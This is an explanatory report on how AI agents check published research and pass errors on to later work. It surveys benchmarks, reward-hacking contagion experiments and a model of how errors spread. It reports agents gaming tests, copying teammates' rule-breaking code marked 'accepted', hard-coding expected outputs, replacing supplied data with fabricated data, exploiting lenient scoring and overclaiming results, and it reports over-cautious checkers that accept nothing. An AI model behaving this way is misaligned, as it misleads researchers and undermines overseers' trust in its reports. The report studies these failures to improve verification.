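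Having an agent redo a paper's analysis from its written methods would be a noisy way to detect errors. In Kohler and colleagues' test, the published numbers were all reproducible, yet up to 15% of the agents' estimates pointed in the opposite direction. Wherever the numbers differed, another agent compared the checking agent's program with the original. The most common cause was an incomplete description of the method in the paper, followed by mistakes by the checking agent. A mismatch is therefore more often a sign that the paper left something out than that its result is wrong, and telling which requires the original code.

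### Replication with new data

Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce its results exactly even when its claims are wrong. SCORE, a seven-year project with 865 researchers, tested claims from social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018. Saunders recounts in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* that only about half of the studies the project tried to replicate held up. An agent that reran the code of all those studies without a mistake would therefore approve many claims that fail on new data.

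*ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on the harder job of checking claims against new data, which they must find themselves. It contains 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the agent must write a plan before the analysis, follow it, and then interpret the result against the original claim. The grading has 3,128 checkpoints, so an agent earns partial credit for finding the right dataset even if its final verdict is wrong.

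Some of the 39 claims are known not to replicate, so an agent that always reports success cannot get a perfect score. One weakness is that even in the version without the original code, the agent can read the full paper, including its results. Kohler and colleagues object that the agent is supposed to reach these results independently, and their own agents had been prone to copying such results.

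Machine learning is an easier field for replication, because an agent can often rerun the experiment. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task they removed one results figure, and the agent had an hour and a small share of a graphics processor to reproduce it, scaling the experiment down if necessary. They then trained Faraday, a fairly small model that uses OpenAI's Codex to write code, on these tasks. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. It was also less likely than the larger models to hard-code the expected output instead of running the experiment.

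This suggests that developers can train agents to replicate research carefully. But the training could also teach agents to favor published results even when they are wrong. The grader scored each attempt partly on how closely the new figure resembled the published one and how well it supported the paper's claim, so an honest agent that showed a paper was wrong would lose marks on both. The grader also scored scientific integrity and whether the experiment tested what the paper describes, which works against this incentive. Such conflicts are presumably rare in training because it uses famous papers, but a checker would most need to resist favoring the published result when papers are less reliable.

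### Reading papers for mistakes

Reading a paper takes far fewer resources than rerunning its analysis, so agents can check many more papers by reading them. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, December 2025) describes a checker run on 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning venues. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or totals that don't add up, and a second copy tried to filter out false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

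The researchers reviewed 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263, so about 17% were false alarms. This is probably the best false-alarm figure for any AI checker of published work, but the flags came from 60 papers in which the checker had already reported a serious mistake, so the rate could be higher in ordinary papers. The researchers who judged the flags had also built the checker.

Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers to measure what the checker missed. The checker caught 60% of them, doing best on formulas (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

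Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The serious ones matter more to an agent that reuses a paper, and the checker was fairly good at identifying them. It labelled 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious, and the human reviewers agreed with 62 of these labels. The reviewers also judged 24 others to be serious. In one example, a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have known the right figure from its training.

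*To Err Is Human* probably makes finding errors look easier than it is. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from May 2025, presents a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to need a published correction or a retraction. None of the models tested found more than about 21% of them. The models were older than GPT-5, which explains some of the difference in results, but the errors had also occurred naturally and been missed by reviewers.

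In eight runs on the same papers, the models rarely found the same errors again. A single run that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that a paper has none, although several runs together might find more errors than one. *SciReview*, a newer benchmark, uses conceptual errors that experts plant to look plausible in context, and it excludes mistakes that a model could catch by looking something up. This should give a better estimate of how well models find errors than planted typos do.

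All of these checkers read only the text, so they would pass a paper that consistently describes a method different from the one actually used. That mismatch is the common fault in the AI-written papers that Lee and colleagues graded.

### Finding wrong values in databases

Many findings reach later users as entries in a database, without the paper they came from. In August 2026 *Nature* reported that an AI's predictions contradicted boiling points in a reference database. A model can learn how boiling points depend on molecular structure and flag entries that don't fit the pattern. Good models predict boiling points to within about 6 K, so they might catch an error of 50 K, but an error of 4 K would not stand out.

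When an AI's prediction contradicts a recorded value, either one could be wrong. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) compares alloy energies predicted by machine-learned models with those in AFLOW, a reference database of quantum-mechanical calculations. It found 15,278 disagreements that at first looked like model failures. Where another database covered the same alloy, its value agreed with the models about five times in six. If the second database is right, the models wrongly contradicted AFLOW in about one in six of those cases.

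That estimate covers only the disputes that a second database could settle. After all the controls, 643 of the apparent failures were confirmed model errors, and 7,067 remained unsettled. Agreement between a model and the second database would also be weaker evidence if the model had learned from that database. The models also had faults that no second database could reveal. Each model estimates the energy of the pure elements, and an error for one element makes its results for all compounds of that element wrong.

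Wrong values do the most harm when an AI searches a database for the best material. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which draws on a project to collect optical properties from published papers, warns that such a search selects for errors. If 1,000 materials have true scores between 0 and 10, and a misplaced decimal point gives one of them a score of 60, a search for the highest score will always pick that one. The paper recommends checking values against the laws of physics, independent papers, and a model's predictions, and leaving out doubtful values that can't be corrected.

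Checking entries against their sources can reduce the error rate, but not to zero. *ORCHID* (2026) describes a database of thermodynamic measurements that had already gone through three rounds of release. A final AI-assisted audit compared a new random sample with the printed pages and found 3 wrong values out of 110 (2.7%, 95% interval 0.9% to 7.7%). Of 100 claims the paper makes about individual records, 7 failed a stricter check.

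### When the checker is also the author

Several developers hope that an agent can catch its own mistakes before anyone reuses them. Fa and Culjak, whose two agents reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D, propose that an analysis should not count as complete until the agent has tried its best to find flaws in it. Journals could never demand this of people because it took too much work, but it takes an agent almost no effort.

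However, refuting a claim can be harder than producing one. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha et al., 2025) gave models wrong solutions to programming problems and asked for an input on which each solution fails. The best models found one for fewer than 9% of the wrong solutions, even though their ratings suggested that they could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch. Newer models are surely better at this than those tested in early 2025.

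*Propose, Critique, Falsify* tests the idea with newer models. In its pipelines, AI agents propose scientific claims, criticise them and try to refute them. The benchmark covers five models and three kinds of claim: biomedical claims, the results of simulated statistical experiments, and judgements of whether an idea is new. It measures the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

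The pipelines didn't reliably lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and answered "uncertain" so often that in many conditions they accepted no claims, which leaves the rate undefined. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, so its rate of 0.75 mostly reflects how many of the claims were false to begin with. Repeatedly asking a model to refine its own answer raised the rate for all five models.

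Neither kind of checker would be much use to a later agent, because the cautious one gives no warning specific to any one claim and the permissive one gives false reassurance. Whether a checker was too cautious or too permissive depended on the model, so a pipeline that works with one model could fail when its developer switches to another. Fa and Culjak propose that the agent go beyond a verdict and run tests that would refute the conclusion if it were false. That may work better, but *Propose, Critique, Falsify* gives some reason to doubt that good instructions alone will be enough.

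### A plan to check papers at publication

Brodeur, who led the 2024 experiment with ChatGPT, also wants to build an automated checking service. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, propose that journals send each submitted paper through a chain of four agents:

1. One extracts the results from the paper.
2. One runs the submitted code and compares its output with those results.
3. One looks for coding errors and irregular data.
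4. One tests whether the main results survive reasonable changes to the analysis.

Each part of the paper's analysis then gets a green, amber or red badge. Editors and authors see the badges first, and readers see them if the journal publishes the paper. A public map would also show how unverified claims spread through citations, so people can see where a deeper check is worth the money.

The pilot would cost $10 million over three years, with most of the money coming from the US National Science Foundation. It would cover 2,500 papers in the first year and 15,000 by the third. US science agencies would start accepting the badges in grant reports in the second year and require them in the third.

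This would deal with the weakest step in ordinary reuse, because the service would report every failure, even when that was inconvenient, before other agents had built on the paper. Despite its name, the proposal is mostly about reproduction, since all four agents work with the data that the authors supply.

The scheme's success would depend on its false-alarm rate. If all 15,000 papers were sound and the agents did as well as Claude Code did for Alizadeh and colleagues, they would fail to match at least one number in about 3,300 papers. Authors would have to contest the red badges, and editors might start to ignore them. Newer models should do better, and human reviewers could check the red cases, but that would raise the cost. The pilot already costs roughly $670 per paper, including the cost of building the system. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues put the average cost of reproducing an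 economics paper without automation at about $365. The case for automation depends on savings after the pilot, when running the agents on one more paper should cost very little.

### What a commissioned check leaves out

All this evidence comes from agents that knew their task was to check. An agent prompted to reproduce a table looks closely at it, but one prompted to improve a method may accept the table without checking it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 study of agents doing their own research. They ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 tasks, and used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. The models and tasks differ from those in the checking studies, so the gap can't be attributed to the instructions alone. Even so, the gap makes it risky to assume that an agent that scores 93% as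 a checker will be equally careful when it builds on earlier findings.

The reproduction studies also used unusually good material. Alizadeh and colleagues chose results that reproduce, and Kohler and colleagues chose papers that people had already verified. Papers written by AI agents are often messier and harder to rerun. A checker may do better on them because they contain more errors to find, or worse because less of the work can be rerun. None of the studies tested this.

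The data can also be wrong, and *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (2026) gives examples. The database records the temperature below which each material conducts electricity without resistance, and automatic checks test whether the source paper states that value for that material. One entry gave 109 K for the compound FeSe. The source paper did state this number and name FeSe, but the figure was for a single layer of atoms on a special base, and ordinary FeSe has a transition near 8 K. Other entries came from theoretical calculations, including 288 K for a hydrogen compound that nobody had measured at that temperature. The database keeps such values, with a note that they are computed, because the checks only test whether the paper states them.

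Reproducing a result can also miss errors. In the runs where The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with data it had made up, rerunning the code on the made-up data would have produced the same excellent accuracy.

Benchmarks also need a known answer to grade against, so they can only score agents on claims that people have already settled. Ding and colleagues point out that no current benchmark can certify a new idea that has no matching paper, no existing dataset and no test that could be run right away. Many of the findings research agents are meant to produce will be of this kind.

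## What AI agents do when they inherit a false result

When an agent takes up a false result during ordinary work, nobody has told it to be suspicious. The result may be a sentence in the background section of its prompt, an entry in a shared file, or code already in the project, while the agent's instructions concern something else. Several experiments in 2026 put agents in this position and recorded what they did. Most used programming tasks, where the agent's work is easy to check.

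### Faulty code in a long project

Reuse should be more likely to expose errors in software than in other fields. A mature project has thousands of automatic tests, each of which checks one behaviour and is reported by name if that behaviour changes. Four things have to happen before reuse exposes an error, and the tests can provide the first two with almost no extra effort, because they make the error matter and give the agent something to notice. Tracing the fault is also easier than in most sciences, since the agent can rerun earlier versions of the code. The agent can then repair the fault without having to publish a correction.

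In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 98 development tasks, called milestones, drawn from the histories of seven open-source projects. Each milestone adds a feature or reworks part of the code, and many depend on earlier ones. The agent works through them in a single codebase, so each milestone starts from the code the agent left behind, including any faults. The agent can run the project's existing tests at any time. After each submission, a copy of the code is tested separately, with an average of 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for behaviour that should not change.

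Each milestone's score combines the share of the new behaviour that works with how much existing behaviour the agent broke. An agent that passed all ten new tests but broke ten old ones would score about 69%. When agents started each milestone from correct human-written code, frontier models scored over 80%. When they built on their own code, the best score was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21%.

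Part of this drop probably comes from how the score is calculated. An old test that stays broken presumably lowers the score again at every later milestone, so one early fault can pull down the score for a whole project. The amount of new behaviour the agents got working kept rising almost in a straight line, but their ability to keep the old behaviour intact levelled off.

Deng and colleagues tracked individual faults by following each test from its first failure through every later milestone, until it passed again or the project ended. At each milestone they recorded whether the failure was new, came from an unrelated change, or was inherited from earlier work, and whether the agent had fixed it. They also recorded tests that could no longer run. They did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the strongest agent tested in its developer's own software, and had another model judge why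 each fault arose.

Ordinary bugs, where the agent worked on the right thing but got the logic wrong, accounted for about 57% of all recorded events. Failures inherited from these bugs made up 12% of all events, and tests that could not run because of them made up 17%, so about half of the events attributed to ordinary bugs were knock-on effects. These are shares of events, not bugs, so a bug that breaks 200 tests counts far more than a bug that breaks one. The share of tests that could not run is a bad sign for exposing errors, because a test that can't run can't reveal other errors in the code it covers.

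The agents fixed some of the broken tests. In *EvoClaw*, a post that describes the benchmark under its earlier name, Deng and Chen report that agents sometimes repair earlier mistakes but that unresolved ones accumulate faster than the agents can fix them. Inherited failures and tests that couldn't run made up a growing share of events as the projects went on.

The agents also seem to have reacted late. For most of the first half of a project, they used fewer steps per milestone than agents doing the same milestones separately, because they already knew the code. Their effort rose sharply only in the later stages, when they had many accumulated errors to debug. Near the end, some agents edited the same files over and over, and others gave up. The agents that scored worst made many repeated edits and rarely ran the tests available to them.

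Some faults never made a test fail. In a milestone for nushell, a command-line program, the specification called for an error message whenever the command "break" is used outside a loop. The agent deleted the function that keeps track of loops and switched off the error for every block of code. The tests still passed because another part of the program happened to catch the misplaced "break". A later agent that needs the deleted function won't find it, and the test results won't show why it is missing.

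#### Separating inherited faults from long conversations

An agent late in a long project has to manage a lot of old conversation as well as faulty code, so inherited errors may not account for all of the 38%. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using 100 chains of real bug reports, 304 bugs in all, in which the fixes change overlapping code. In one condition, the agent worked on each bug in code where people had already fixed the earlier bugs correctly. In the other, the code contained the agent's own earlier fixes, but the agent started a fresh conversation.

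Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs in the corrected code and 36.5% in their own, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's memory. They did worse on their own code in all 21 combinations of model and memory. Agents that kept the full conversation in which they had made the earlier fixes did almost no better, fixing 36.9% of the bugs in their own code.

These averages understate the effect because 100 of the 304 bugs come first in their chain, where the two conditions are identical. If those bugs are about as hard as the rest, success on the other 204 fell from about 59% to about 26%.

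In one chain, the agent had fixed an earlier bug by editing only the two files named in the bug report, but the human fix had also reworked three others. A later test relied on that extra work and failed, even though the agent's new change was correct. The new bug report didn't mention the missing work, so the agent had little reason to suspect it. But inheriting earlier work occasionally helped. With one way of managing memory, GPT-5.5 completed slightly more whole chains on its own code than on the corrected code (25% against 23%). Jin and colleagues think that a correct earlier fix can leave useful context for the next one.

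### When the record marks bad work as accepted

In these benchmarks the agents inherited their own mistakes. Research agents on a shared server inherit work by other agents, often with some mark of approval, such as a good review score. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what such marks do in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. (In a preregistered experiment, the researcher commits to the design and analysis before collecting the data.)

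Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The only way to pass was to break an explicit rule in the instructions. Agents in teams could also open a shared record, a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. It labeled code that passed the tests "accepted" and all other code "rejected". Because of the faulty test, the record marked rule-breaking code as accepted and correct code as rejected.

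In Vaid's first experiment, agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's rule-breaking submission marked accepted went on to break the rule themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted example was enough to have most of the effect, although the models differed:

| Share of agents that broke the rule | No accepted violation in the record | One | Three |
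|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for Luna is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because a sentence in the team instructions told agents that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents were given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given the sentence.

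#### Changing the label

Vaid then showed agents the same submission and changed only its label. Agents copied it far more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and later overturned. For the overturned version, Vaid added one line explaining that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This cut copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still followed an example they had just read was invalid.

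A better reviewer did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 rule-breaking submissions. The other agents could still see these submissions in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of 172 broke the rule anyway.

Vaid suggests two explanations. The label may act as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance as their reason. The record also gives agents a method, since it includes code that passes a test every honest attempt fails. The method probably explains much of the copying, because most agents copied the submission even without a label (74 of 84, compared with 81 of 84 with labels). If so, relabelling a bad submission while leaving it fully visible can only partly solve the problem.

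#### Warnings before and after acceptance

Honest agents could reduce the copying by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After reading the same warning, 20% of agents broke the rule if the rule-breaking submission had no label yet, but 82% did if the record already listed the submission as accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule with no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 did after a second.

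Where the warning appears may also matter. A note in the record, above an honest agent's code, left copying almost unchanged (78 of 84 agents, compared with 81 without it). Telling agents that the record only described what teammates had done also had little effect on GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 86% to 80%. Telling agents that the test was faulty worked better, cutting GPT-4.1's rate to 44%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell only from 95% to 81%.

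Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256. Each agent could see its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent broke the rule in every round. Of the agents with at least one rule-breaking neighbour, 44% broke the rule, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the rule-breaking first spread, 30% of agents were breaking the rule, or 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

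Agents carried the habit over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. There, Vaid followed the first problem with a second one whose record listed no submissions. Of the agents that had seen an accepted violation the first time, 70% broke the rule on the second problem, while the rate was 32% for those that had seen no submissions either time. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. This is mildly reassuring because research agents mostly pass on papers and notes.

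#### Honest mistakes

It is debatable how much of this applies to honest mistakes. Vaid's agents copied something that their instructions forbade, but no rule stops an agent from reusing a number it doesn't know is wrong, so it may do so even more readily. On the other hand, Vaid's agents could pass the test only by copying, while reusing a wrong number brings no such advantage unless it happens to make the agent's own result look good. An agent that learns that an audit has overturned a number has little reason to keep using it, so a reversal might well reduce reuse by more than the drop from 96% to 68%.

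The effect of approval seems more likely to carry over to false findings. If an automatic check passes something false, later agents have a reason to use it, which a warning must then overcome. It would be surprising if this happened only with rule-breaking. But Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about mistaken scientific claims.

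The faulty test is the one thing in the experiments that resembles an honest mistake. The agents inherited it, and nobody had asked them to audit it. An agent that followed the rule and failed the test without reporting the fault did nothing wrong, but it left the next agent with the same faulty test. Only agents that reported the fault exposed it.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted violation. This suggests a true rate above 96% in this set-up, and it is the best result in any of these experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, though, and the company's other models may not do as well. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied violations from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

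### False claims in research tasks

Research tasks seldom come with a test that fails if a result is false. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports that a fabricated dataset reached the final write-up without comment in 49.56% of 450 runs.

Agents do much better when their task makes them measure the quantity that the false claim describes. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a simulation of a detector in ice and asked them to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the arrival times of their light. In five runs, the background section of the prompt included the false claim that electrons deliver a larger share of their light at the very start. All five agents computed this share, found that it was about twice as large for muons at the closer distances, and stated that the claim was wrong.

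This is close to what optimists about reuse would hope for, but the test was easy. The prompt told the agents to compute the quantity the claim was about, so they were in effect checking the claim, even though the instructions didn't call it a check. The claim was also badly wrong, because it reversed the direction of a twofold difference. Five successes out of five are also compatible with a true success rate of only about 55%.

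#### Defending a claim against one's own data

A few steps after treating someone else's claim carefully, one of the same five agents defended a false claim of its own. It decided that the overall spread of arrival times was the best way to tell the particles apart, and argued that the geometry of a muon's path spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own simulation had given a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at a distance of 10 metres. It also dismissed the share of early light as unreliable, although its own table contradicted this.

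In seven of 28 runs, the agent's result held up when Eulig reran the agent's method on the same data, but the agent's explanation contradicted those data or extended to conditions the agent hadn't tested. This happened in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other frontier models.

Three of the seven came from the five runs in which agents had no hints about what to measure, and all three went wrong in the same way. Each agent calculated the fraction of light that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of the event's own duration. At 10 metres the fractions were 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial flash. At 25 metres, both fractions were 0.51.

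Muons in fact produce the sharper flash. In the same simulated events at 10 metres, the fraction of light arriving within the first nanosecond was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Electrons produce much more light overall, so a few late arrivals stretch the event's duration and push most of the light into its first quarter. None of the three agents ran the comparison that would have shown this, although they had all the data for it.

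A second agent that reused this finding at 10 metres would get good results, which would seem to confirm the wrong explanation. At 25 metres the method would fail, and the agent might blame its own simulation. Eulig proposes retesting every claim under slightly different conditions before anyone accepts it, which takes little effort. In the 28 runs, this caught the cases where agents had generalised too far. Catching the others required comparing the claim with a measurement already known to be right, which is harder to find in new research.

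#### 800 research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the study that found overclaiming in most of its analyses, suggests that Eulig's cases reflect a wider weakness. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks built from published papers. The agent is told what was known before the paper and what puzzle remained, but not the method or the answer. It then takes the project from an idea to a written report and reviews that report. Eight combinations of model and agent software each did every task, for 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

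In these runs, an agent inherits its own earlier work. If it makes a mistake while running the experiment, its analysis and report build on that mistake. Experts read complete runs, including the code, logs and data, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Most patterns belong to a single stage of the work, such as planning or writing. A separate group covers failures that span stages, including errors that pass from one stage to the next and projects that drift from their original goal.

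The study attributes these patterns to one root cause, the lack of a "metacognitive loop". Agents don't reliably compare what they have written with what they found, revise the text when the two disagree, or ask whether their approach was sound. They failed to do this reliably even though every run ended with a stage for such a review. An agent may pass on a wrong claim even when its own files contain the number that contradicts it.

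Another AI agent with access to all the files labelled the 800 runs. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, its agreement with them on individual patterns was 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model that read only the transcript, in one pass, reached 0.53. The counts are therefore probably reasonably accurate, but the labels for how deeply an agent thought about its work are the least certain, and the idea of a missing loop relies on them.

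*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* also attributes the weakness to the models rather than the software around them, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and software. But the comparison can't separate the two, because six of the eight combinations used Claude Code and no model ran in more than one kind of agent software. The study leaves open whether better software could make up for the missing loop. The answer matters for reuse, because adding a compulsory checking step to a shared platform is much easier than retraining every model that uses it.

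### Agents that reported faults nobody asked about

Some agents do report faults in the work they are given. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched for better solutions to problems in quantum computing, chip design, astronomy and other fields. For most of these problems, one person chose the task and wrote the notes, the starting solution and the scoring program. The agents' job was to get a better score, but several of them also found and reported faults in these materials.

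Two agents on a task about arranging quantum circuits found that the checking program Ganesan had supplied still contained unfilled placeholders and crashed. Both worked around it and said so in their reports. Another agent on the same task noticed that two of the benchmark's files were identical. On a different problem, an agent found that a mathematical step in the supplied code broke down at a point in the best known solution, and it documented a fix.

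Agents sometimes reported faults that benefited them. Ganesan describes four incidents in which agents took advantage of lenient scoring. In two, the agents had said so in their notebooks or final messages before Ganesan found the problem in the scores. One of these disclosures was not entirely spontaneous, because it came after the agents were asked about risks for a reviewer.

These cases show that agents can report faults in material they were only supposed to use. They don't show how often agents do so, because Ganesan did not count the faults that agents saw and passed over, and the cases all come from one operator and mostly one model. Several of the reported faults were easy to notice because they crashed a program or left a calculation without a valid number.

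Ganesan read the agents' notebooks and updated the task notes after each session, and these notes were the main way lessons passed from one session to the next. On a platform without someone in this role, a fault that an agent mentions in its notebook may not be passed on.

No check caught a less obvious error in one of the system's fully autonomous runs. An agent had chosen the problem of sorting 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, where the record is 180. It also wrote the scoring scale but reversed it, so designs with more comparisons scored higher. A design with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking design with 179 would have scored 0.364.

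The automatic validation confirmed that the scoring program gave the right values for known designs, but it did not test whether better designs scored higher. A second agent audited the task by trying to get invalid designs past the program, and all 23 attempts failed. This agent read the scale as its author had intended and reported that the record scored 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that 0.545 did not match the 0.4545 in the results, but did not work out why.

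Six agents had meanwhile worked on the problem under the reversed scale. None found a design with 179 comparisons, so the fault did no damage. If one had, the system would have treated the design as a worse result and left it out of the report. Ganesan had made the same mistake earlier, on the chip-design task, but cancelled that launch before any agent started.

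## When one error spreads through later work

In Vaid's networks, a single planted agent started a rule violation that neighbouring agents copied from one another. A false finding could spread through a group of agents in the same way. How far it spreads depends on how readily agents take it up, how readily they drop it, and who reads whom. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, combined these three factors in a mathematical model similar to those used for epidemics, and fitted it to small teams of language-model agents.

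### Adopting and dropping a claim

The model follows one false claim through a team that works in rounds. In each round, every agent reads the latest output of certain other agents and writes something new. An agent adopts the claim if its own output states it or relies on it, so mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count. β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from reading the output of one agent that holds it. δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it by the next round, whether because it forgets, notices the mistake or checks an outside source.

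If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then for the next round:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The first part covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that newly adopts the claim. The symbol ∏ multiplies the chances that each agent j that agent i reads doesn't pass the claim on. For example, if agent i reads two agents that both hold the claim and β is 0.5, the chance that neither passes it on is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so agent i adopts it with probability 0.75.

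While few agents hold the claim, each round multiplies the number that do by about 1 − δ + β × ρ. The network's spectral radius, ρ (rho), measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. It can be found by giving every agent the number 1, then repeatedly replacing each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. Over many steps, the average factor by which the numbers grow per step is ρ. The claim spreads in the early rounds if the multiplier is above 1, that is, when β × ρ > δ.

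Suppose six agents all read one another. Each adds up the other five agents' numbers, so the numbers grow fivefold at every step and the spectral radius ρ is 5. Suppose also, with invented rates, that each reading passes on the claim with probability β = 0.1 and that an agent holding the claim drops it with probability δ = 0.2 each round. Then β × ρ is 0.5, which is above δ, and the number of agents holding the claim at first grows by a factor of 1 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3 per round. Growth slows as fewer agents are left to adopt the claim, and eventually about 55% hold it at any given time. If δ were 0.6 instead, the factor would be 0.9 and the claim would die out. To stop the claim, agents would have to drop it more than half the time each round, even though a single reading passes it on only one time in ten.

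The model gives average outcomes, but in a small group the claim can die out by chance. In the first case, there is a 12% chance that it disappears in the first round because no other agent adopts it and the only agent holding it drops it.

The equation also leaves out warnings between agents and treats each agent as dropping the claim on its own. Vaid's agents broke the rule far less often after a single warning in the team chat, so a team that discusses its mistakes could do much better than the model predicts.

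### What the fitted values show

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by running teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each of four arrangements. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as holding it once its output contained the exact codeword. The spectral radii in the table follow from the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | β | δ | Agents holding the codeword at the end |
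|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central agent exchanges messages with four others | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| A chain, where each agent reads only the one before it | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| A chain with some random links back | 0 to 1.7, depending on the links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |

Agents almost never dropped the codeword. Even at the highest δ in the table, 0.025, β would have to be below 0.005, or one reading in 200, for a claim to die out among six agents that all read one another.

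These values provide very little evidence about whether agents correct errors, because a random codeword is neither true nor false and the agents had no reason to drop it. The counting method may also have hidden cases where agents did drop it. Once all five agents in a trial held the codeword, the researchers recorded all five as holding it for the remaining rounds. The values do show that agents keep repeating what they see when nothing contradicts it.

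In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's instructions in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In five of them, all three or four agents came to rely on the notice in every run, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Adding a reviewer agent did not reliably stop the notice from spreading. But agents are supposed to follow their instructions, and the reviewers may have had nothing to compare the notice with. When the researchers instead put a plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message, it seldom reached the team's final output. The rate was 12% or lower for nearly every combination of framework and task, though it was 47% for one.

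The fitted β also changed with the arrangement, from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 where every agent reads every other, so a value measured in one network may not hold in another. The behaviour differs less than β does, because an agent that reads four holders of the codeword at β = 0.37 still adopts it 84% of the time.

How far an error spreads also depends heavily on where it starts. In two of the frameworks, a supervisor agent relays all the work. An error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while the infection rate for an error that started with a worker was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. In research, the closest thing to a supervisor is probably a dataset or scoring program that everybody in a field uses.

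### Findings that build only on earlier findings

The condition for growth doesn't account for the chain in the table. The first agent reads no other agent, so its number falls to zero at the first step. The second agent's number falls to zero at the next step, and after five steps all the numbers are zero. The spectral radius is therefore 0 and β × ρ can never exceed δ, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

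The condition tests whether a claim can keep spreading by returning to agents that have already passed it on. In a chain, the claim travels from one end to the other only once, but it can still reach everyone if almost no agents drop it. Xie and colleagues fitted the chain with the full equation, which works without loops, and describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

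Published findings form a network without loops, because a paper can normally cite only earlier work. Even an archive of a million papers therefore has a spectral radius of zero, so the condition can't predict how many of them an error will reach. The condition is better suited to a forum such as ClawInstitute, where agents revise their posts in response to one another.

Suppose three later findings build on each finding in an archive, and each has a 0.5 probability of containing any given error from it. One false finding then leads to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 others on average, those lead to 2.25, and so on. By the tenth generation there are about 58 new false findings and 170 in total, not counting the first. If each generation takes agents a day, this takes ten days.

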